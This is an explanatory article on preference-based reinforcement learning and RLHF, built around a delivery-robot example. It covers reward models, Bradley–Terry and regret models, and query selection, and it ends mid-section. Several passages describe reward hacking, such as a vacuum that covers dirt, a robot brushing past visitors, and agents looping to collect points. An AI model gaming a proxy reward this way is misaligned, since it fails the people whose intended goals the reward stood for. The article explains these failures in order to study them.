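# Preference-based reinforcement learning: combining environment rewards with human preferences

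## Two sources of reward and why they are combined

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, usually produced by a rule that a designer writes before training begins. In preference-based reinforcement learning, people provide a second source of reward by watching what the agent does and judging it. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, define the field strictly, as learning in which relative judgments ("this run was better than that one") replace numerical reward altogether. In practice, however, many designers already have a reward that is partly right and want to use people's judgments alongside it.

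### A robot crossing a lobby

A delivery robot carries parcels from the street door of an office building to the reception desk. Once a second, its sensors record its position, its speed and the positions of the people around it, which together form the state. The robot then takes an action, here a speed and a heading, and a new state follows, partly by chance because people move unpredictably. The robot's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. One delivery is an episode, the full sequence of states and actions in it is a trajectory, and a short piece of a trajectory, say two seconds of video, is a clip. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the standard mathematical framework for these ideas, the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state, the action and chance.

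The robot's environment reward is the number its program assigns to each step without any person having watched. Let it be 100 when the parcel reaches the desk and zero at every other step. The return of a trajectory τ is the sum of its rewards, with later ones usually discounted:

R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a parcel that arrives at step 20 yields a return of 100 × 0.99²⁰, or about 82. If it arrives six seconds later, the return is about 77. The program has no term for speed, so discounting alone makes the quicker route better. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible random outcomes, weighted by their probability.

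Now suppose the 20-second route runs between two people in conversation, close enough to brush a sleeve, and the 26-second route goes around them. The robot will learn to go between them, even though people dislike this, because the environment reward doesn't account for their dislike. The building's managers want parcels to arrive promptly and visitors to be left in peace. This is the intended objective, and the environment reward is only a proxy for it. Researchers use the term reward hacking when an agent scores high on a proxy through behavior that is bad by the intended objective. Wirth and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt, and so covers the dirt up.

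The program could account for this dislike by subtracting points whenever the robot comes within a meter of someone, but the right penalty is hard to choose. With a penalty of three points, the route between the two people still scores higher, by about 79 to 77. With a penalty of several hundred, the robot may do best on a busy morning to wait by the door until the lobby empties. A meter may also be the wrong distance for a robot that approaches from behind. Reward designers often face this difficulty, including in serious applications. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a model of medical treatment that assigned a reward of −60 to the patient's death, a figure they call largely arbitrary. Most people could say which of two treatment courses went better, even if they couldn't justify a number like that.

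### What each signal carries

*Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) describes environment reward as flawless but poor in information, and human feedback as rich in information but flawed. In the lobby, the environment reward is sparse and delayed. The robot receives zero for the first nineteen steps whatever it does, and the 100 it receives at the end does not indicate which turn was the right one. A person watching can object as soon as the robot heads for the wrong corridor, because they already have an idea of where it leads.

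Knox and Stone call the environment reward "flawless" by definition. If the reward specifies the task, then the best behavior is whatever maximizes it, and the reward cannot be wrong. That holds in chess, or for a car that has to get up a hill. The definition doesn't help in the lobby, where the managers never agreed that arrival time was all that mattered.

In either case, a program can easily compute the environment reward millions of times and get the same answer for the same step. Tetris shows how much this helps. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had human trainers reward or punish an agent's moves, and by its third game the agent cleared about 66 lines. Of the four self-taught programs they list for comparison, one cleared 5 lines at that stage and the others none. But 66 was also the human-trained agent's peak, while one of the self-taught programs cleared more than 586,000 lines a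 game after 3,000 games of practice. The numbers come from separate experiments, so the ratio is rough. Still, human training clearly produced decent play much sooner, and optimizing an exact score over many games led to far better play.

Human judgments take more time to collect than environment rewards. Agents built on deep neural networks may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score in full. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) addressed this with a reward model, a function (in their case a neural network) that learns to give higher scores to the behavior people prefer and then scores the agent in their place. People judged less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment. Each judgment took 3 to 5 seconds, and each experiment required between 30 minutes and 5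 hours of human time.

The judgments are also noisy. Trainers make mistakes and get bored, and Knox and Stone note that their standards rise as the agent improves, so what they reward changes over time. People can judge only what they see, so if the robot scrapes the parcel against a pillar outside the camera's view, or brushes the sleeve a second after the clip ends, their answer won't reflect it. Kaufmann and colleagues report a related concern from work in which people marked progress and setbacks within a single run: these people may focus on short-term actions that are easy to judge and never communicate what they want in the longer term.

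### Four roles for preferences

A designer who has both an environment reward and human preferences can use the preferences to replace the reward, correct it, or help the agent learn to earn it, or can weigh the two against each other. These options reflect different beliefs about which signal defines success.

If human feedback replaces the environment reward, people become the only authority on what counts as good behavior. *TAMER* states the assumption that behavior is correct if and only if the human trainer deems it correct. In the lobby example, the managers would delete the 100 points and have people judge whole crossings, including late parcels. This is the natural choice where no usable reward exists. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had swarm robotics in mind, where an expert can hardly write a reward or demonstrate the target behavior but can often still rank what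 the robots do. Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, because they saw no clear way to write a reward for it by hand. The drawback of replacing the environment reward is that people must convey everything, including the parts a program could have scored automatically.

Where preferences compete with the environment reward, both count, and the agent maximizes a mixture:

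r = r_env + λ · r_pref

Here r_env is the environment reward, r_pref is the reward learned from preferences, and λ is the preference weight. The two signals define success only together, and the choice of λ sets how many seconds of delay a wider berth is worth. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) starts from nearly the lobby problem, a robot that saves travel time by moving aggressively near people. It uses the environment reward to specify what to do and human feedback to specify how. The researchers collected 350 human comparisons of simulated off-road drives, together with the reasons for each choice, and added the learned reward at λ = 0.2. In the example drives shown, the robot kept further from obstacles, and the share of drives that reached the goal without a collision rose from 67.5 to 77.5 percent.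 The test was small, with four obstacle layouts and no moving people. The two signals also did not purely compete, because the environment reward already favored reaching the goal and penalized collisions, so the human signal partly helped the robot do what the environment reward already encouraged.

Using preferences to correct the environment reward assumes that both signals reflect a single objective. The written reward is then evidence of what the designer meant, good in the situations the designer had in mind and unreliable elsewhere. Kaufmann and colleagues classify such proxy rewards as a form of human feedback that describes the task partially or inaccurately and can be filled in by later observation of the agent. A designer who treats the signals as competing sees the five points separating the two routes as a real benefit to weigh against the visitors' comfort. If the designer is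 instead correcting the reward, they may conclude that the five points were an error because whoever wrote the program forgot to account for people in the lobby.

In the guiding role, by contrast, the environment reward alone defines good behavior, and people's judgments serve only to help the agent reach it sooner. Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, make this a formal constraint: long after the human has stopped training the agent, the set of optimal policies must be the same as under the environment reward alone. Wirth and colleagues classify such methods as "learning with advice", outside preference-based learning proper. Under this constraint, a person's disapproval could help the lobby robot find the desk in its first week, but any learned avoidance of close passes would fade, and the robot would eventually go between the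 two people again.

The formula alone does not determine which role preferences play. One of the eight combinations that Knox and Stone tried in 2010 uses the same weighted sum as Nayak and colleagues, but the weight λ shrinks by 2 percent after every episode. About 13 percent of it remains after a hundred episodes and almost none after five hundred, so preferences guide learning rather than permanently competing with the environment reward, as they do when λ is fixed. Misjudging the role causes problems either way. The robot jostles visitors if the managers treat an incomplete reward as final, but it may be courteous and slow to arrive if they defer entirely to people who watch two-second clips.

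### Comparisons and approval signals

People can express a judgment in two basic forms, as a preference or as an approval signal. A preference identifies the better of two behaviors, while an approval signal is a positive or negative score for a single action or behavior. For the Tetris experiments in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) told trainers that they would teach the agent through positive and negative reinforcement, with about ten minutes of practice and fifteen of real training.

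Approval is quick to give and applies to a definite moment, so the algorithm doesn't have to infer which part of a long run the person meant. But a score depends on the trainer's unstated standard. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that absolute feedback generally depends on some policy as an implicit baseline. A visitor who has watched the robot bump into chairs all Monday may applaud when it passes someone at half a meter, then scold it for the same pass on Friday, when it usually gives people more room. In a comparison, the other clip is the baseline. Comparisons therefore tend to be more consistent and less subjective, and Christiano and colleagues found them easier for people to provide in some domains.

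However, a choice between two clips gives the learner at most one bit of information, and it cannot express that both were unacceptable. With so little information, a reward model can credit the wrong feature. For example, if the preferred crossings all happened to pass the window, the model may learn to reward passing the window. Some researchers therefore ask people for more than a choice. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error (2026)* cites findings that graded comparisons, which record how strongly a person prefers one behavior, work better than either-or answers. Wirth and colleagues were more cautious about richer answers in general, because it is unclear whether people can supply the extra detail reliably.

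Scores can be converted into comparisons. If one crossing got a 7 and another a 4, the first ranks higher, but the scores can't be recovered from that ranking alone. *Pref-GUIDE (2025)* takes scores that people give in real time, which are inconsistent over time, and converts them into preferences before training a reward model.

What people compare also matters. Wirth and colleagues distinguish preferences between actions, between states and between trajectories. A person choosing between a left and a right turn for the robot has to foresee where each leads, but can compare two finished crossings just by having watched them. Trajectory preferences are therefore the most common kind. The algorithm then has to work out what in the crossing led to the preference. This is even harder when the two crossings began differently, because the person may simply have preferred the emptier lobby.

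### From approval to language models

Researchers combined human and environmental reward before the field had its name. Thomaz and Breazeal had built a learner that maximized the sum of the two before *TAMER*, which in 2008 dropped the environment reward and learned a model of the trainer's approval. In 2011 two groups independently turned to relative judgments. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had a robot demonstrate candidate policies for an expert to rank, and used the rankings to learn an estimate of each policy's return. Cheng and colleagues learned to rank the actions available in each state. These early systems handled small problems, often with hand-chosen features. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used deep networks and short clips to extend the approach to Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of moving parts. Researchers then applied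 it to text. In *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2022) recount that for summarization, training on preferences instead of an automatic word-overlap score brought results closer to what human readers thought good. With language models, the name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" took over. It first referred to the same idea and later, in the usage of Kaufmann and colleagues, to a wider family that also includes approval, corrections and comments in plain language. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)* presents the method as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned preference models.

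## Learning a reward function from comparisons

Suppose the managers of the office building stop looking for the right penalty for close passes and compare clips of the robot instead. The algorithm that trains the policy needs a reward at every step, so their choices have to be converted into numbers. The procedure Christiano and colleagues used for this in 2017 became standard.

### The training loop

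The policy and the reward model are both neural networks here, and the reward model scores one step at a time, given the robot's observation and action. Training repeats five steps:

1. The policy drives the robot for a while and produces trajectories.
2. A program cuts clips of one or two seconds from the trajectories and shows them to a person in pairs.
3. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or answers that they can't tell. The program stores the choices and ties and discards the rest.
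4. The program adjusts the reward model to fit the stored answers.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the reward model's scores, just as it would on an environment reward, and the new policy produces the next trajectories.

In practice these steps run at the same time, so the reward keeps changing while the policy learns from it. The first clips come from a policy that acts at random, and in the robotics experiments they supplied a quarter of all comparisons. Comparisons then become less frequent but continue, because a better policy reaches situations that the early clips didn't contain. A robot that still bumps into chairs by the street door, for example, never gets close enough to the desk for anyone to judge how it approaches the receptionist. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, their agent for the video game Pong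 sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally indefinitely.

### From choices to scores

To fit the reward model, the program needs a rule that turns scores into a prediction about what people will choose. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for ranking by paired comparisons. Write R̂(A) for the sum of the reward model's scores over the steps of clip A. The predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is

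P(A ≻ B) = exp(R̂(A)) / [exp(R̂(A)) + exp(R̂(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R̂(A) − R̂(B))))

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 percent. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of three points gives about 95 percent. Chess rating systems similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other.

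The program then searches for scores that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, summed over all stored comparisons:

loss = −Σ [μ_A log P(A ≻ B) + μ_B log P(B ≻ A)]

Here μ_A is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B, μ_B is the reverse, and a tie sets both to one half. In the example, a choice of A adds −log 0.73, or 0.31, to the loss. A choice of B adds 1.31, because the reward model gave it only a 27 percent chance. Each answer also changes the gap between the two scores, in proportion to how unexpected the answer was. A choice of A widens the gap with a gradient of size 0.27, and a choice of B narrows it with a gradient of size 0.73. If people choose A 73 percent of the time, these changes cancel and the gap stays at one point.

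The reward model scores individual steps, and similar steps appear in many clips, so it can learn which moments matter even though a single comparison doesn't identify them. If crossings that pass very close to visitors keep losing comparisons, whatever else happens in them, the steps close to visitors end up with low scores.

People also make mistakes when comparing clips. The plain formula gives a chance of about 1 in 22,000 that someone picks a clip scoring ten points lower, so one careless keystroke could distort the scores badly. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 percent of answers are random, which caps the predicted chance of either choice at 95 percent. They also averaged several reward models trained on different samples of the answers, and used the disagreement among them to pick which clips to show next.

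### How the learned reward compared with the true one

Christiano and colleagues tested this method on tasks that already had a reward, which they used to grade the agents. They hid the reward from two sets of agents, training one on human comparisons and the other on the answers of a simulated teacher, which always prefers the clip with the higher reward. They trained a third set directly on the reward.

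On eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward, agents trained on 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated answers, they performed slightly better, even though performance was measured by the true reward. The researchers' explanation is that the reward model gives credit to behavior that usually comes before a high reward, so the agent gets feedback on good actions sooner.

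Seven Atari games proved harder. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 simulated answers matched or nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. In Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on simulated answers came close to that level but learned more slowly, and in Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a good deal without reaching it. Agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons performed similarly to or slightly worse than agents trained on the same number of simulated answers, and often about as well as agents trained on 40 percent fewer simulated answers. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback did not get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

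Human comparisons outperformed the alternatives on two tasks. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely scores. People rewarded any progress toward overtaking, and the agent they trained outscored one trained on the game's own points. On a four-legged robot called Ant, human comparisons clearly outperformed simulated ones because the instructions told raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

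These results showed that a few hours of comparisons could replace a reward function. They are weaker evidence of how good human feedback is, because each human result came from a single run and the researchers judged the clips for two of the robotics tasks. Comparisons seemed to be an adequate substitute for exact numbers. The robotics agents did much worse when the simulated teacher gave each clip's true total reward instead of choosing between clips, probably because the totals varied so widely that the reward model had trouble predicting them. In the Atari games, neither kind of answer was consistently better.

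### What comparisons leave undetermined

A reward model can predict every choice correctly and still differ from the reward that people have in mind. Add a constant c to the reward of every step. A clip of k steps gains ck, and if both clips have k steps, the gain cancels:

(R(A) + ck) − (R(B) + ck) = R(A) − R(B)

Adding the same constant to every Bradley–Terry score changes neither the predicted choices nor the loss. The data therefore determine the scores only up to an added constant, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*

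The constant does no harm if all episodes have the same length, because it raises every return by the same amount. But it can reverse the goal if the agent's behavior determines when the episode ends. Suppose the lobby robot loses one point per step until the parcel reaches the desk. Without discounting, a 20-step delivery has a return of −20 and a 26-step delivery −26, so the robot hurries. Adding two points to every step changes these returns to 20 and 26, while a robot that circles the lobby for 300 steps collects 300. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe this reversal in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* and ran into it in their own experiments. Christiano and colleagues had removed variable-length episodes from all their tasks. The reason they gave was that the moment an episode ends already contains information about the task, but the change also made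 the constant harmless.

In principle, asking a wider range of questions would determine the constant. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited comparisons among clips of every length, including empty ones, determine the reward of every possible step. Their proof requires that people make errors exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, at a known rate. A manager would probably struggle to say whether two seconds of driving is better than no clip, so designers usually set the constant by convention. Christiano and colleagues, for example, shifted the learned scores to average zero.

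The scale of the scores is ambiguous too. A fuller version of the formula multiplies the difference in reward by a number β that represents how consistently people choose:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

The choices determine only the product of β and the difference in reward. Suppose attentive managers prefer the wide berth 90 percent of the time, while managers who answer between meetings prefer it 73 percent of the time. With β set to 1, the learned rewards for the two routes differ by 2.2 points for the first group and 1.0 for the second, even if both groups dislike close passes equally. An agent trained on the learned reward alone will behave the same under either scale. But when a designer adds that reward to an environment reward, the scale and the constant can both change which behavior earns the most total reward.

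People's inconsistency, however, makes the relative sizes of rewards measurable. If people always chose the clip with the higher total, their answers would reveal only an order, and Knox and colleagues show why an order may not be enough. They compare a safe action worth nothing with a gamble that has even odds of winning some amount or losing 10 points. The gamble is better on average if the win is worth 11 points, and the safe action is better if it is worth 9. A person who never errs would rank the win, the safe action and the loss in the same order in both cases. Errors that become rarer as the gap in reward grows would distinguish the two cases, but the learned sizes would then depend on people erring exactly as the formula describes.

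An error rate can't be estimated from a single answer, so some researchers look for other signs of how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times or agreement between annotators, assuming that quick or unanimous answers tend to reflect strong preferences. Because some people answer faster than others, the method compares response times only within groups of comparable answers, such as those from one person. On artificial data with simulated response times, it needed 61 to 83 percent as many comparisons to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) also reports large gains from response times, in experiments on preferences between images.

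Managers may split evenly between two clips because the clips are equally good, or because one is better in a way that most of them missed. Xing (2026) models this in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* by letting β vary from pair to pair, according to how much of the relevant difference people notice. Uneven attention can change the ranking, whereas equal attention to every pair only rescales the scores. In Xing's example, options A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and most people choose the better option in every pair. For one set of β values, they prefer A to both B and C 60 percent of the time, and B to C 88 percent of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons ranks B first, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

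More answers of the same kind wouldn't correct this, since Xing also proves that choices alone are not enough to separate value from attention. Pukdee and colleagues show that when no set of scores can reproduce the actual choice frequencies, the fitted scores give the closest match averaged over the pairs that people saw. The learned ranking can therefore depend on which pairs the designer showed.

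### Do people add up rewards?

Everything so far assumes that people judge a clip by the total reward of its steps. Christiano and colleagues encouraged this by telling raters to consider only what they saw in the clip and, for the Atari games, to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Without such instructions, people may judge differently. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds toward the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

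Their alternative is to score a clip by its regret, meaning how much its actions cost compared with the best available ones. Let V\*(s) be the highest expected return obtainable from state s, and let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return from first taking action a and then acting as well as possible. The difference between them, A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), is the optimal advantage of the action. It is zero for a best action and negative for any other. The regret of a clip σ adds up these losses with the sign reversed, and people should prefer the clip with less of it:

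regret(σ) = Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))))

Suppose an agent on a grid receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, and two clips both start ten steps from that goal. The agent moves two steps closer in the first clip and two steps further away in the second. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. The first clip has no regret. The second has a regret of 4, because the agent has taken two steps and still needs twelve, for a total of fourteen instead of ten. The regret model therefore predicts that 98 percent of people will prefer the first clip.

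To see which model better fits people's choices, Knox and colleagues taught participants a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a small amount for each move. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. On preferences not used for fitting, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the summed-reward model, compared with 0.69 for giving each clip a 50% chance. Even when the difference in summed reward between two clips was held fixed, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more.

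The gap between the models looks consistent but small. A loss of 0.57 means that the regret model typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 57 percent, compared with 54 percent for summed reward, so both left most of the variation unexplained. With small sets of human preferences, rewards learned through the regret model led to near-optimal deliveries more often, though both models always reached that standard with large sets. The comparison favored summed reward, because the researchers had collected a second batch of clip pairs specifically to help it. Without that batch, summed reward produced policies worse than random movement.

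The regret model also accounts for a constant added to the reward. Adding two points per step changes which actions are best, so it changes the regret of each clip and the choices that people should make. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences based on regret always identify the correct set of best policies, whereas preferences based on summed reward may not. But regret is harder to compute, because it depends on V\* and Q\*, which change every time the reward model does. Knox and colleagues had to approximate them from a set of policies prepared in advance, and they tested this only on small grids.

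A more basic objection to the regret model is that people can't compare a clip with the best behavior if they don't know what that is. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) raises this objection and proposes a model between summed reward and regret, in which a person adds up the rewards in the clip and then estimates how well the policy they are watching would do from there. This model distinguishes a robot heading for the desk from one heading away, without requiring the person to know the best behavior. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) similarly accounts for what the person believes will happen next, and shows that an agent can still infer the person's goals whatever those beliefs are. The models also treat luck differently. Buying a winning lottery ticket counts as a good decision under summed reward but a bad one under regret, despite the win.

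People may not follow any one of these models consistently. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the delivery game again and tried to move people toward summed reward or toward regret. Displaying either quantity next to the clips shifted choices toward it, as did teaching people to calculate it. When participants then judged clips from an unfamiliar game, training in summed reward still had an effect but training in regret did not, perhaps because the calculation was tiring and perhaps because people already leaned toward regret. Wording, tested with only nine people per group, had a weaker influence. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people slightly toward summed reward, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" made no statistically significant difference. Still, a designer who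 fits summed reward to the answers of untrained raters is probably using the wrong model.

### When an advantage function is used as a reward

If people judge clips by regret, the success of the standard procedure needs an explanation. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer one in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. Both preference models score a clip by a sum over its steps, but the standard model sums rewards and the regret model sums advantages. So if people judge by regret, a program that fits step scores to their choices will learn advantages, even though its designer calls the result a reward.

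Using an exact advantage function as the reward is harmless. The best action in every state scores zero and all others score less, so an agent that maximizes the total always takes a best action, as it would under the original reward. It may even learn faster, because the robot would lose points as soon as it took a wrong turn in the lobby, rather than only when the parcel arrived late. In tests on small grid worlds, agents needed less experience to learn from an estimated advantage function than from the true reward. The Enduro result fits this account, since raters who favor any progress toward overtaking are rewarding an improvement in the car's prospects.

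A learned advantage function is only approximate, however, and the undetermined constant means that the best action in a state may score above or below zero. These errors add up when an agent can return to where it started. If a loop has a positive total, the agent can collect unlimited points by repeating it, and never finishes the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the episode as soon as it can, even in a task where it should carry on. Knox and colleagues compared agents that maximized these totals with agents that took the action with the highest learned advantage at each step, a choice the constant cannot affect. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those 75 the loop totals correctly predicted which would do better.

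A partial remedy is to let clips run past the end of the episode, with zero reward for each extra step. Two clips of equal length can then contain different numbers of steps from before the episode ended, so a constant added to the reward for those steps no longer cancels when the clips are compared. In the experiments, this brought the best action's score closer to zero, but not all the way. The researchers warn that, even with this remedy, the learned function often has an arbitrary bias toward ending the episode or prolonging it.

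## Choosing the comparisons and collecting the answers

An hour of driving through the lobby produces 1,800 two-second clips, which can form about 1.6 million pairs. A person who spent four seconds on each pair would need about 1,800 hours to judge them all. Designers instead collect a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons, so the learned reward depends heavily on which pairs people see and how they answer.

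### Which pair to show next

The simplest method picks pairs at random. This requires almost no computation, but many of the comparisons have obvious answers. Christiano and colleagues instead picked pairs on which several reward models disagreed, which avoids many of the obvious comparisons.

Suppose three reward models fit the managers' answers so far equally well, so each has a one-in-three chance of being correct. For each pair of clips, the table shows each model's predicted probability that a manager will prefer the first clip.

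| Pair of clips | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean crossing, or collision with a chair | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
| Wide berth, or quick close pass | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0.35 bits |
| Left or right around an empty table | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

If a manager prefers the clean crossing, Bayes' rule multiplies each model's probability by 0.9 and rescales the results to add up to one. If the manager prefers the collision, the rule multiplies each probability by 0.1 instead. Either way, all three models return to one third, so the answer doesn't help identify the right model. In the second pair, a preference for the wide berth raises Model 1's probability to 60 percent and lowers Model 3's to 7 percent.

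Expected information gain measures this change. Let w stand for the unknown reward and H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

gain = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]

The second term is the average uncertainty that remains after the answer. Three equally likely models have an entropy of 1.58 bits. Either answer to the second pair reduces this to 1.23 bits, a gain of 0.35 bits.

The third pair shows that an unpredictable answer isn't necessarily informative. Some methods use a single model and pick the pairs for which its prediction is closest to 50 percent. They would pick this pair first, even though the answer can't help distinguish between the three models.

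Choosing clips by disagreement can also miss errors that all the models share. If the early clips contained no close passes, all three models might wrongly treat close passes as harmless. Because the models agree, this method would not select the clips that the managers would need to see to correct the error.

### PEBBLE

*PEBBLE* (2021) became the common baseline for work on using fewer human answers. It addresses two sources of waste in the earlier training loop. A policy that acts at random produces clips that are hardly worth judging, and the reinforcement learning algorithms that Christiano and colleagues used discard experience after each update. PEBBLE works as follows:

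1. Before anyone answers a question, the policy practices reaching unfamiliar states. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of the distance between the current state and its k-th nearest neighbor among the states visited so far, so the robot earns more in parts of the lobby it has rarely visited.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from the stored experience, and a person compares them.
3. The program fits the reward model to all the answers collected so far.
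4. The new reward model rescores every stored step, replacing the old scores.
5. The policy trains on the stored steps while the robot continues to drive and adds new ones. After a set number of steps, the process returns to step 2.

Step 5 uses off-policy learning, meaning that the policy learns from steps that earlier versions of it took. This saves a lot of driving, but it makes the rescoring in step 4 necessary. An early reward model might score a close pass at 0.2 and a later one at −0.5. Without rescoring, the policy would learn from both scores.

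*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared PEBBLE with an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE did better on most of them, especially the robot-arm tasks. Both methods had the initial practice and the same disagreement-based queries, so PEBBLE's advantage probably came from reusing experience.

### Near the current policy or far from it

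The benefit of careful query selection varies between studies. Lee and colleagues tested several schemes with PEBBLE on a four-legged walking robot. Choosing pairs by disagreement or by the unpredictability of the answer worked better than choosing at random, but choosing pairs to be as different as possible from one another did not, and it slowed the program down. With a simulated teacher that could declare ties, the uncertainty-based schemes drew more ties than the others and still produced better walking.

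Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point to other results in which elaborate schemes barely beat random choice. They attribute this to where the clips come from. PEBBLE's stored experience dates back to the start of training, and the reward models may disagree most about behavior that the policy has since abandoned. If the lobby robot now reaches the desk but crowds the receptionist, another question about an old clip of it stuck behind a plant won't help it much.

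Hu and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that had to cross a square to reach a goal. Both random and disagreement-based selection often picked clips from places that the current policy no longer visited. The agent learned much faster when clips came only from recent trajectories. In existing software, this change can be as simple as shrinking the store the program draws queries from. On walking tasks, performance fell when the researchers drew 20 or 50 percent of the queries from the full store, hoping to find better behavior there.

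This approach makes the reward model accurate in the situations the policy currently encounters, which is what the policy needs to improve. The model may be inaccurate elsewhere, which matters if the managers want to use the learned reward in a second building. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) aims for a reward that carries over to new settings, and designs the environments in which the queries take place. If every route through the lobby passes visitors at the same distance, no pair of clips can show how much delay a wider berth is worth, but adding a second corridor to a simulated lobby can make that comparison possible.

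CRED assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as path length and distance traveled on grass, and maintains a probability distribution over the weights. To build a query, it draws many sets of weights from this distribution and keeps a few that differ from each other. For each set, it computes the trajectory the robot would follow if those were the person's true weights. It then finds the pair of trajectories with the highest expected information gain. An outer search repeats this in different environments, changing the terrain, the wind or object positions, and uses the results so far to choose the next environment.

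Accuracy here is the correlation between the learned and true rewards, measured with ten simulated users. CRED reached 0.998 on a lunar landing task, 0.979 for a robot arm carrying coffee over a cluttered table, and 0.906 for a delivery robot choosing a route. A method that built its queries around the current best estimate of the reward leveled off at around 0.6.

Tung and colleagues then tested CRED with 25 people, who answered six queries for each task and method. The median correlation was 0.97 on the table task and 0.78 on the delivery task. Showing random trajectories in random environments gave 0.75 and 0.57, although the difference on the table task was not statistically significant. Queries that are informative in theory can still be hard for people to answer. In simulation, the random method was the only alternative that performed about as well as CRED on the delivery task, but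 people found its trajectories harder to compare, rating ease of choice at 4.5 out of 7, against 6 for CRED.

The researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the robot arm away from electronics. The study therefore shows that six answers can recover an assigned preference when the designer already knows which features matter, but people's own preferences may be less clear-cut.

### Asking in batches

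Most of these methods need the answer to one question before they can choose the next one well, so either the person or the robot has to wait. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) first collect many candidate pairs and then ask about a selection of them in one batch, so several people can answer in parallel.

In each round, the algorithm draws a reward at random from those that fit the answers so far, trains a policy on it, and records the resulting trajectories. The random draws make the robot try different behaviors without a direct search for the most informative policy, which would be computationally intractable in general. The algorithm repeats these rounds without asking any questions until the candidate pairs are expected to provide enough new information, and then picks the most useful pairs.

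The selection uses a method from the design of experiments. For each pair, let x be the vector of differences between the two trajectories' features. The algorithm tries to maximize the determinant of

V = λI + Σ xxᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and λ, here, is a small constant unrelated to the preference weight. The determinant is larger when the comparisons cover all the features. Suppose the features are delay and closeness to visitors, and λ is 1. Three comparisons that each differ by one unit of delay give a determinant of 4. Two that differ in delay and one that differs in closeness give 6, so the algorithm prefers the mixed set.

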